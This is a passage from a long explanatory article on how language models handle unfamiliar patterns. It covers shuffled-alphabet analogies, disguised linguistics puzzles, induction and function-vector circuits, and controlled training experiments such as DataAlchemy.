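| 32 | 0 (copying) | 100% | 83% |
| 32 | 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 32 | 3 | 32% | 13% |

In the rows with no rules, the model only had to copy the string, yet it made mistakes on 12% of eight-token strings when the tokens were random. Random tokens therefore lower accuracy partly because the model has trouble with unusual input. But with seven rules, the loss of accuracy from random tokens at that length grows from 12 percentage points to 43, so familiar symbols also helped the model infer or apply the rules. The drop in accuracy with length is harder to interpret, because small errors add up over a long string. Results for combinations of many operations are also hard to interpret, because a few examples may fit more than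 one combination.

Inside a model, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers. In another experiment, Mirchandani and colleagues generated random vectors that corresponded to no token and fed them to a version of PaLM, a Google model, with 8 billion weights. On simple patterns with one-token answers, the model did about as well as it did with real tokens, provided the random vectors were spread out no more widely than the real ones. Doubling the spread lowered accuracy. The model can't have had any associations with the random vectors, so its success on the simple patterns must have come from how the vectors were arranged in the prompt.

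The researchers also had models continue curves. They turned a sine wave, y = a·sin(bx), into a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, gave the model three or five full periods and had it write the next numbers. Several models continued the wave almost perfectly, and did better with more periods. In a harder version, y = ax·sin(bx), the swings grow, so the correct continuation includes numbers higher than any in the prompt. Copying an earlier period would fail, but larger models still did fairly well. This test relies on familiar symbols, because continuing the curve depends on the order of the numbers, such as 90 being more than 80. The same method let a robot arm finish a table-sweeping motion after a person had guided it through the first two-thirds.

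### What random symbols rule out

A model can't recall the exact puzzle when the tokens are random, but it may already know the rule. Swapping, reversing and repeating are common in programming lessons, spreadsheets and word games, so the model may have learned each operation from thousands of examples. Still, a model that could only handle inputs similar to its training examples could not apply these operations to random tokens, if "similar" meant sharing the same words.

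On ARC, the model lost nearly half its correct answers when the problems were written in random tokens, possibly in part because published solutions became harder to recall. Random tokens also lowered its score on newly generated strings from 75% to 58%, and recall can't explain that drop because the model had no solutions to remember. The simplest explanation for both drops is that the model had a general ability to continue patterns, which worked better with symbols it knew well.

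Familiarity with the rule seems to matter too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares two rules on the ordinary alphabet in models from the Gemma and Qwen families. One replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet (a b c becomes a b d), and the other replaces the first letter with the previous one (b c d becomes a c d). After two examples, both models mostly solved the forward rule, but the backward rule was harder. On the backward rule, Gemma got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time. This is roughly what the interpolation claim predicts, because text runs through the alphabet forwards far more often than backwards. The comparison isn't perfect, because the backward rule also requires the model to write the changed letter before any of the others.

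*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found similarly mixed results across a wider range of problems, including logic, programming and drawing. It introduced "counterfactual tasks", which keep the reasoning procedure of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions. GPT-4 and three other models beat random guessing on most of these tasks but did worse on them than on the usual versions.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

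The longest argument about such tests concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people see similarities. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave text-davinci-003 problems like this, along with number grids, word analogies and stories. On most types of letter-string problem, the model scored higher than the average of 57 university students. The researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

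In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether the result depended on the alphabet, which must be among the most common sequences in any training set. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, or replaced it with an invented alphabet of symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. For example, if b and u trade places, "a u c d" becomes a run of four consecutive letters. They gave the problems to three OpenAI models and about 260 people.

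On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did worse, especially with symbols. The gap narrowed on harder problems, where the new string also differed from the example in some other way, such as being longer or running backwards. People scored 36% on these and GPT-4 27%. People's accuracy on the harder problems also dropped substantially with the invented alphabets.

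The results were different for number grids, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing that Webb and his co-authors had invented for their study. GPT-4 scored 81% with digits and 79% with symbols, while people scored about 71% on both. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. The bottom right cell comes at the end of the text, so the model can fill it by ordinary continuation, but to fill a gap elsewhere it must also use what comes after the gap. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine checks, so it had not simply misread the grid.

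The two results suggest that strange symbols are most harmful when a rule depends on their order. Lewis and Mitchell left number progressions out of the symbol grids because the symbols had no order, and the remaining rules mostly depend on which cells are the same. Letter-string problems, however, depend almost entirely on order. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replicated the success on ordinary grids with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

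### Whether counting explains the failures

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To tell how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to find their positions in a list, and language models were known to be bad at this. GPT-4 scored 21.7% on problems that used a fully shuffled alphabet and steps of one or two letters, but it did about as well as people when it could write and run code.

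Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply includes a worked example using a shuffled alphabet. Part of the alphabet runs q a h v g m, and another part runs k w b f z t. GPT-4 had to work out what k w b f becomes if q a h v becomes q a h m. Without being told to use positions or code, it wrote code that turned q a h v into the positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 17. The last number had risen by two, so GPT-4 moved two places on from f and correctly answered k w b t.

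A control experiment supports the counting explanation. When the researchers told the same code-writing model not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%. GPT-4 without code was also bad at the counting step. It correctly said how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were 10.8% of the time when they were no more than two places apart. Letting it write out its reasoning in words helped somewhat, but not enough to match people. To check for recall, the researchers also made a second shuffled alphabet, and the model with code did about as well on it.

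Lewis and Mitchell weren't persuaded. They pointed out that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter, only which letter comes next in the given order. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in a shuffled or invented alphabet, it was right every time. They added that counting positions goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to avoid arithmetic.

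Both sides are partly right, because the two checks measured different skills. Finding the letter after f in a printed list takes a single lookup, but working out from an example that the rule is "move on two places" requires comparing positions, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably without code. Difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain the errors on problems that use neighbouring letters, though, since a lookup should usually be enough for those. Even with code, GPT-4 missed 20 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps in the preprint's smaller sample, including every problem that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

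Many of those errors were reasonable. Suppose the example sorts five letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet by exchanging the second and fourth. A solver could infer either "sort the letters" or "exchange the second and fourth", and the two rules give different answers for the next string. In the preprint, 46% of GPT-4's errors fitted a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The published version puts GPT-4's share at 38%. So a low score on these problems partly reflects solvers choosing a different valid rule from the one the researchers preferred.

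Webb and colleagues accept that the code translated an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, but they argue that people also solve new problems by relating them to ones they know. That seems right, and it makes the process harder to describe simply as "interpolation". A system that turns shuffled letters into numbers relies on familiar material, but it also has to choose that translation, which it could not get from a stored answer to the puzzle.

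### The same problems on current models

Newer models have made much of this argument outdated. In a November 2026 study, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five models. They do not mention any use of code execution. Each model answered 600 problems with one-letter steps and 600 with two-letter steps.

| Solver | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
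|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the study by Webb and colleagues | not given | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 makes almost no mistakes on problems that GPT-4 mostly failed. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 89% on one-letter steps. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately tested models that had to answer immediately, while GPT-5.4 could reason first, so the improvement may come as much from working through the problem as from recognising patterns better at first sight. Either way, a language model can now solve these problems with a shuffled alphabet.

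Performance also varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 did worse than people on two-letter steps and took the longest on one-letter steps, at about 64 seconds per problem. Repairing a sequence was again the hardest task for several models. With two-letter steps, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Because Qwen3.8-27B does well elsewhere, its score looks more like the result of consistently applying some other rule than of random error. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

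The high scores are less conclusive because Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, and because Webb and colleagues had put their problems online by 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. That exposure alone can't be enough for a high score, though, or the weaker models would have done better. Testing models on a newly shuffled alphabet would be an easy way to check whether it helped.

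### Disguised and invented languages

Puzzles from linguistics competitions have richer rules than letter-string problems, which use a few simple operations. A typical puzzle gives sentences in a little-known language with English translations, and contestants work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. However, models may already know the language. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, fully solved 19 puzzles, mostly easier ones in well-known languages.

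Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *LINGOLY-TOO* by disguising the languages. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, and consistently replaced the letters of each language with others, in up to six different ways. The replacements had to preserve the patterns needed to solve the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the vowel before it. The eight vowels form four pairs that each take one ending, so the researchers exchanged only whole pairs or the vowels within them. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and found that the disguised puzzles could still be solved by the same reasoning.

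The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. GPT-5 had the top score on the disguised ones, 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest. Knowledge of the languages explains much of the gap. Disguising a Japanese or a Finnish puzzle lowered scores by 59 percentage points on average, while the effect was usually smaller for languages with few speakers. When the researchers removed the information needed to work out the answers, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

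Some of the drop may occur because strange spelling makes the puzzles harder for any reader. Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 people with six of the easier puzzles, and the changed spelling lowered their scores by 5.7 percentage points. On the same six puzzles, the average model lost about 8.6 points, but reasoning models lost only 5.8, almost the same as people. On easy puzzles, then, the best models of the time depended no more on familiar spelling than people did. The trial didn't include the hard puzzles, where GPT-5 failed more than two-thirds of the time, so the same may not be true of them.

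Khouja and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as brittle. They also scored each model on its worst result across the disguised versions of each question, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. This measure exaggerates the problem, since a solver that makes occasional random mistakes will always do worse on the worst of six attempts than on average. A better sign of inconsistency is that the models sometimes drew different conclusions from the same evidence in the written reasoning the researchers inspected. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and scores on letter strings have risen so far that 48% probably understates what current models can do.

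Other researchers describe the rules instead of giving examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models without giving sample sentences. These languages had features that are rare or unknown in real ones. In one test, two prompts listed the same letter pairs, which hardly ever occur in English. One prompt presented the pairs as building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, while the other asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that only repeated material from its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in both stories.

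In GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, 57% of letter pairs came from the list, compared with 0.2% when it was asked for English. Qwen, with its reasoning mode on, and OLMo showed similar gaps. Llama, which had only been pretrained, barely used the pairs in either case, and the researchers could not reliably tell its two sets of stories apart. A harder test asked for translations into a language that shared no characters with the prompt, and some models produced exact matches to the answer key.

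Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that these results refute what they call the "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis, that models rely only on surface patterns such as which symbols tend to occur together. The evidence against that hypothesis is good, because the surface patterns of English pointed towards the wrong answers. The researchers also searched eight large training collections for 19 telling phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated text. But they counted movement in the right direction as success, which is much easier to achieve than following a rule correctly. The instructions were also in plain English and used familiar ideas such as word order and endings, so the models had to combine known parts in a way that was probably new, but did not have to discover a rule themselves.

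## How a transformer carries a pattern forward

To continue a pattern of random words, a model has to put words that may never have appeared together in training into the right places. Researchers have found some of the parts of transformers that do this, and these parts explain how a model can continue a pattern even when its words are random. How they form during training is also relevant to whether this success counts as generalising beyond the training data.

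### Attention

A transformer passes the vectors for the tokens in a prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the position's existing vector, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

An attention layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, which encodes the information needed there, a key, which encodes what the position can be matched on, and a value, which is the information it can pass on. To update a position, the head multiplies its query with the key of every position up to and including it, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. This gives each position a score s, which the head turns into a share of attention:

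share of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 give shares of about 96%, 2% and 2%, so the output is almost entirely the first value. Training fixes how a head computes queries, keys and values, but the shares depend on the prompt, so the same head can connect different positions in different texts.

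### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a prompt contains "Chev escalate" and later ends with "Chev". An induction head makes "escalate" a more likely next token. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies across which token was there. The vector at "escalate" now also records that "Chev" came just before.
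2. The head in the later layer, working at the final "Chev", has a query that encodes "Chev". This matches the key at "escalate", because of the record added in step 1.
3. The later head copies "escalate" to the final position, which raises its probability as the next token.

A single layer can't do this the same way, because "escalate" and the second "Chev" have nothing in common until the first head adds its record.

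Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* why the operation doesn't depend on the symbols. They gave a simplified two-layer transformer lists of labelled items and trained it to supply one item's label. The items and labels were random vectors, redrawn each time, so there was nothing to memorise. They proved that, under idealised training, the model's weights could change in only 19 independent ways. In practice, only three of these mattered. One links each label to the item before it, another uses that link to find the queried item's label, and the third outputs the label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

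In this model, the score for comparing a queried item a with a recorded item b is simply

score = β (a · b)

where β is a single learned number. If the vectors have 64 random coordinates with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, an item compared with itself scores about 64β, while two unrelated items usually score within about 8β of zero. The formula contains nothing about any particular item, so it works just as well for items that were absent from training. Token vectors in a real language model aren't random, and its matching is messier. But Olsson and colleagues make the same point about induction heads in general, which can work out of distribution as long as the earlier part of the text is a good guide to the later part.

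Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested whether a learned copying rule works on sequences unlike those in training. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 symbols in which some symbols were much more common than others and a random run of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice. In the out-of-distribution test, all symbols were equally common and the repeated run was 25 symbols long. A two-layer model at first learned only which symbols were common, which helped on sequences like those in training but not on the new ones. After about 2,000 training steps it abruptly learned to copy, and its errors fell on both kinds of sequence. A one-layer model learned which symbols were common but never learned to copy.

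### Removing the heads

Researchers find induction heads in a trained model by giving it the same sequence of random tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that, on the second pass, goes to the token that followed the current one the first time. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) measured these scores in eight small open models. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 by chance.

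A high score doesn't show that the model relies on the head, so Saldaña Ulloa switched off the top head in each model and compared the loss of copying ability with the effect of switching off 24 random heads. Switching off the top head did clearly more damage in three models, by 9.6, 4.3 and 2.1 standard deviations. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance, possibly because other heads do the same job. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used a looser standard for what counts as an induction head and found 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights.

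Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced copying about as much as removing the head did, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. A feed-forward block can't move information between positions, so it can't do the copying by itself, but the model evidently needs it to prepare or use what the heads move.

Song and colleagues removed many more heads at once, switching off the 50 strongest induction heads in pretrained models with roughly 7 to 11 billion weights. One task was to label objects as sports, plants or animals, following examples in the prompt. With these ordinary labels, removing the heads hardly affected the models. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, removing induction heads did far more damage than removing randomly chosen heads. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can answer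 the ordinary version from memorised facts but need the induction heads to work out what a strange symbol stands for. This would also help explain why random symbols lower scores on pattern tests, since the models can't use memorised facts to interpret them.

Removing induction heads also harmed performance on step-by-step mathematics, even when the problems used ordinary wording. The tests used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a version of it with random numbers and with symbols in place of names and objects.

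| Model and test | All heads | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, ordinary problems | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama2-70B, symbol version | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B, ordinary problems | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama3-70B, symbol version | 96% | 51% | 94% |

The symbol version uses only 12 problem templates, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. The large drops on ordinary problems may occur because a written solution reuses earlier results, which the model has to copy from one step to the next.

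### Carrying a task instead of a token

Copying can't explain every kind of in-context learning. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the next word should be "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, in this example something like "give the capital", which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made it perform the task on an input with no examples, or in the middle of ordinary text. To some extent, adding two function vectors together made the model perform a combined task.

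To find these heads, researchers first record a head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing, which hides the task from the model. Finally, they replace that one head's output with the recorded average and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum into the model as it processed shuffled prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their 12 models.

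Yin and Steinhardt also compared function-vector heads with induction heads. The two groups barely overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some heads that carry tasks. When the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task demonstrated by a few examples) little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced it severely.

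This contradicts Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but the two groups measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The balance may also depend on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers several times. These models relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, including on few-shot tasks, though function-vector heads remained important.

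Some circuits work out a change to a familiar procedure. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave a model prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the answer is 7. They transplanted activity between prompts along particular paths and found several heads working in parallel, each supplying a different piece of the "+1". The circuit keeps ordinary addition, which would give 6, and adds a correction inferred from the examples. The model also used this mechanism for base-8 addition and for multiple-choice questions with every answer letter shifted by one.

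### A circuit that works with roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit that handles abstract rules. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a three-word pattern and the start of a third. For the rule ABA, the prompt might read "lamp fork lamp, rain desk rain, milk shoe", and the answer is "milk". For ABB, the last word repeats the second. The words were random and no word appeared in more than one example, so the model could not copy what had followed an earlier "shoe". It got 95% right.

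Yang and colleagues propose that the model continues a pattern in three stages. In early layers, symbol-abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it and record its role, such as "same as the first". In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the ends of the earlier examples and predict the role that should come next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

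The main experiment transplanted activity between two prompts:

- "lamp fork lamp, milk shoe" follows ABA, so the answer is "milk".
- "fork lamp lamp, shoe milk" follows ABB, so the answer is again "milk".

The actual prompts had one more example. Both prompts have the same answer, and their complete examples end in the same word. If a head carried the word itself, moving its output from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it carried the role "same as the second", the move should make the model favour "shoe", which is wrong for both prompts. Moving the output of particular heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "shoe". To test the later heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words of the prompt. The outputs of these heads carried the word itself.

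They then switched off heads in order of their measured effect. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead started with the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them for a similar drop. The symbolic induction heads were largely separate from ordinary induction heads, as the two scores had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function-vector scores, so a function vector may, at least for rules like these, be the output of a circuit that predicts roles.

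This is good evidence that a language model can represent a word's role somewhat separately from the word. But it covers only two very simple rules in one model, and the transplants used 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The early and middle heads also kept some information about which words were present, so the separation was incomplete and the circuit only approximates symbol processing. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models reason better about some content than about other content.

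### Why training produces these circuits

Ordinary text repeats itself a great deal. A novel keeps using its characters' names, and programs contain the same phrases over and over. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much repetition a model needs by training 60 small transformers on artificial text. They varied the frequency F, which is how often a token reappears after an earlier pair such as "Chev escalate", and the reliability R, which is how often the same token then follows it again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary of roughly

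R = 0.156 × F^(−0.378)

If such tokens make up 10% of the text, the old continuation has to recur about 37% of the time, and if they make up 1%, it has to recur about 89% of the time. Below the boundary, induction heads didn't form. In separate experiments on natural text, the researchers could predict when the heads would appear from the amount of text in each training step, and the number of weights in the model made no significant difference to the timing.

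Repetition also speeds up learning, and Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain why mathematically in *The emergence of sparse attention*. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so the one useful token among T gets 1/T of the attention, and the model learns very slowly from it. If the token appears B times, its share is B/T, and in their simplified model the initial period of little progress becomes B times shorter. In a lookup task like the one Muşat and colleagues used, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner. With too much repetition, some models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer in the prompt, that failed when nothing repeated.

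The variety of the training data also affects whether a model learns to copy. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated runs from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, their two-layer model didn't learn to copy within 20,000 training steps. With small pools, it memorised the runs instead. A model's ability to learn from the prompt can also fade during training. Kapl and colleagues trained models to label handwritten characters. When each character always had the same label, the models at first used the examples in the prompt, then gradually relied more on memorised labels. When the labels changed in every sequence, accuracy from the prompt alone rose to almost 100%.

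In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, which suggested that learning to copy might help them form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model, leaving out of its training loss the tokens it could have copied from an earlier repeated pair, which made up 31.7% of the training text. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the right answer never appeared in the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

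Function-vector heads also formed in the new model, so they don't seem to need strong copying first. But some weaker induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for copying. Both models also performed poorly on the tasks.

### Learned from text, usable on new content

An induction head can be seen as a general procedure, because it copies any symbol, including symbols that never occurred together in training. It can also be seen as one more regularity learned from the training distribution, because models learn to repeat from text that repeats itself, and the heads wouldn't form if text repeated itself less.

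The second reading is right about where the circuit comes from, and some of the circuit's limits probably have the same origin. *Copy-Paste Language Models* found that ordinary models copy random sequences less accurately as the distance between the two occurrences grows. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) argues that, by symmetry, a transformer should also be able to form an "anti-induction" circuit, which copies the token before an earlier occurrence rather than the one after it. Next-token prediction presumably rewards the forward version far more often. Function vectors may be less abstract than their name suggests. They can change a model's behaviour and still vary with the format of the prompt, according to work cited in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026).

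But a procedure's origin doesn't determine which inputs it can handle. Song and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same kind of task, and found that a network trained on a small pool of patterns memorised them, while one trained on a varied pool learned a copying rule. Both networks learned entirely from their training data, but only the second could copy runs it had never seen. The two readings are therefore compatible, because the training distribution determines which procedures a model acquires, and some of those procedures work on content from outside it.

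That counts against the claim that models only blend similar training examples, unless examples count as similar when all they share is an abstract structure, such as a repeated part.

The circuits provide less evidence about unfamiliar rules, because repeating an item, matching two items and adding one are all familiar operations. The "+1" circuit shows that a model can combine such operations when the examples require it, which goes further than retrieving a stored routine. But none of these experiments required an operation that the model couldn't have assembled from familiar ones.

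## Controlled tests with known training data or altered problems

Because outsiders can't inspect most commercial training data, some researchers train a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves, then test it on problems that differ from that data in one way, such as length. Others test a large model on altered versions of problems it should be able to solve. Results from small models are clearer, but researchers disagree about how far they apply to large ones.

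### Lines, waves and their sums

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on lists of numbers instead of text. Each list alternated the inputs and outputs of one function (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on), and the model had to predict each output. The function changed from list to list, so the model could do well only by working out the function from the earlier examples.

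In one experiment, the functions were weighted sums of 20 input numbers. All 20 inputs affected the sum in half of the functions, and only two did in the rest. The model predicted both kinds about as well as models trained on one kind alone, so it could distinguish them from the examples. Models trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

The researchers trained another model on an even mix of straight lines and waves. It learned to continue either, so they tested it on weighted sums of the two:

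f(x) = w × line(x) + (1 − w) × wave(x)

The predictions were reasonable when w was close to 0 or 1, where the function is almost a pure wave or a pure line. When both parts contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and no longer followed the examples. The model handled waves of moderately rare frequency but failed when the frequency was below 0.01 or above 5. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training lists would have had frequencies that extreme.

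This is close to what we'd expect from a pure interpolator. The model behaved as if a line plus a wave had a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples could raise. But its training had never rewarded it for adding two functions. Models trained on text may be different, since text is full of things made by combining other things, and some of these models could continue a wave whose swings kept growing. Yadlowsky and colleagues left open whether their result applies to language. They tried to train a version that read numbers as tokens, but it barely learned.

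### DataAlchemy and the "mirage"

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether a model that writes such steps can apply them to problems unlike those in its training data. They created an artificial world called DataAlchemy, where each problem consists of a string of letters and a list of operations to perform on it. The standard strings have four letters, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 of them, and there are only two operations:

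- Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. APPLE would become NCCYR.
- Shifting moves every letter one place along, and the letter pushed off one end reappears at the other. APPLE would become EAPPL if shifted to the right and PPLEA if shifted to the left. The paper defines the shift as a move to the right, but most of its worked examples go to the left.

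The main model had four layers and used vectors of 32 numbers, which implies well under a million weights. The researchers trained it from scratch to perform two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. It solved every test problem that used the same pair of operations as its training data. They then tested models on pairs missing from training.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
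|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 100% |
| The three other pairs | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| The three other pairs | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model performed the operations in the order it had learned. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, so the answer was correct even though the steps were in the wrong order.

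The two middle rows are more revealing. Asked to rotate AAAD twice, the model correctly wrote NNNQ, then shifted the letters to the left to get NNQN instead of rotating them back to AAAD. It had trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations, and the only one that began with a rotation ended with a shift. In training, the model could therefore ignore the second instruction after a rotation and always shift without making a mistake. Its rare correct answers were probably coincidences, because shifting and rotating have the same effect only on strings such as ANAN, which make up 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

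So the model did learn a rule, but the rule fitted its three training pairs and failed on the fourth. Three pairs are very few to learn from, and Song and colleagues' copying models learned a general rule only when their training data was varied enough. DataAlchemy would be a harsher test of transformers if it had dozens of operations and left a few of the many possible pairs out of training.

A little extra training quickly fixed the failures. Training on about 0.015% of the unseen data, which would be roughly 70 strings, was generally enough for the model to handle a new pair. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. That description is fair, but a model that needs so few examples must already have had most of what the task requires.

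The tests of length have a similar weakness, because each model's training problems all had the same length and gave no indication that length could vary. The failures are still real. A model trained only on four-letter strings got none right with two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained on two operations also failed on one or three. Asked to rotate AABD once, one of them wrote a longer chain and finished with AABD, which is the result of rotating twice. Scores at other lengths improved when the researchers filled the model's input with several training strings instead of blank padding.

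A model trained only on strings of the letters A to M also failed when asked to rotate NNNO twice, even though its training data presumably included many second steps that turned N into A. It had learned the operation as a second step but could not use it as a first step. This is stronger evidence of shallow learning than the failure on an untrained length.

Finally, the researchers altered the format of the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Insertions lowered scores the most and deletions relatively little. Changes to the letters or operation labels affected scores, while changes to the rest of the prompt rarely did. But changing a letter or a label also changes the problem, so these scores don't measure sensitivity to format alone.

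Zhao and colleagues also give theoretical arguments. Under one theorem, test error is at most the sum of the training error, an allowance for sample size, and a term that grows with the distance between the training and test data. This is an upper limit, so a model could still do well far from its training data. Under another theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. However, the proof assumes that each new element, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, and that assumption already contains the conclusion.

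Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and they keep the phrase in the version published in July 2026. The experiments show that a model can write correct-looking steps without having learned the procedure those steps seem to follow, but they don't show that models trained on more varied problems have the same limit.

### Shortest routes on unfamiliar maps

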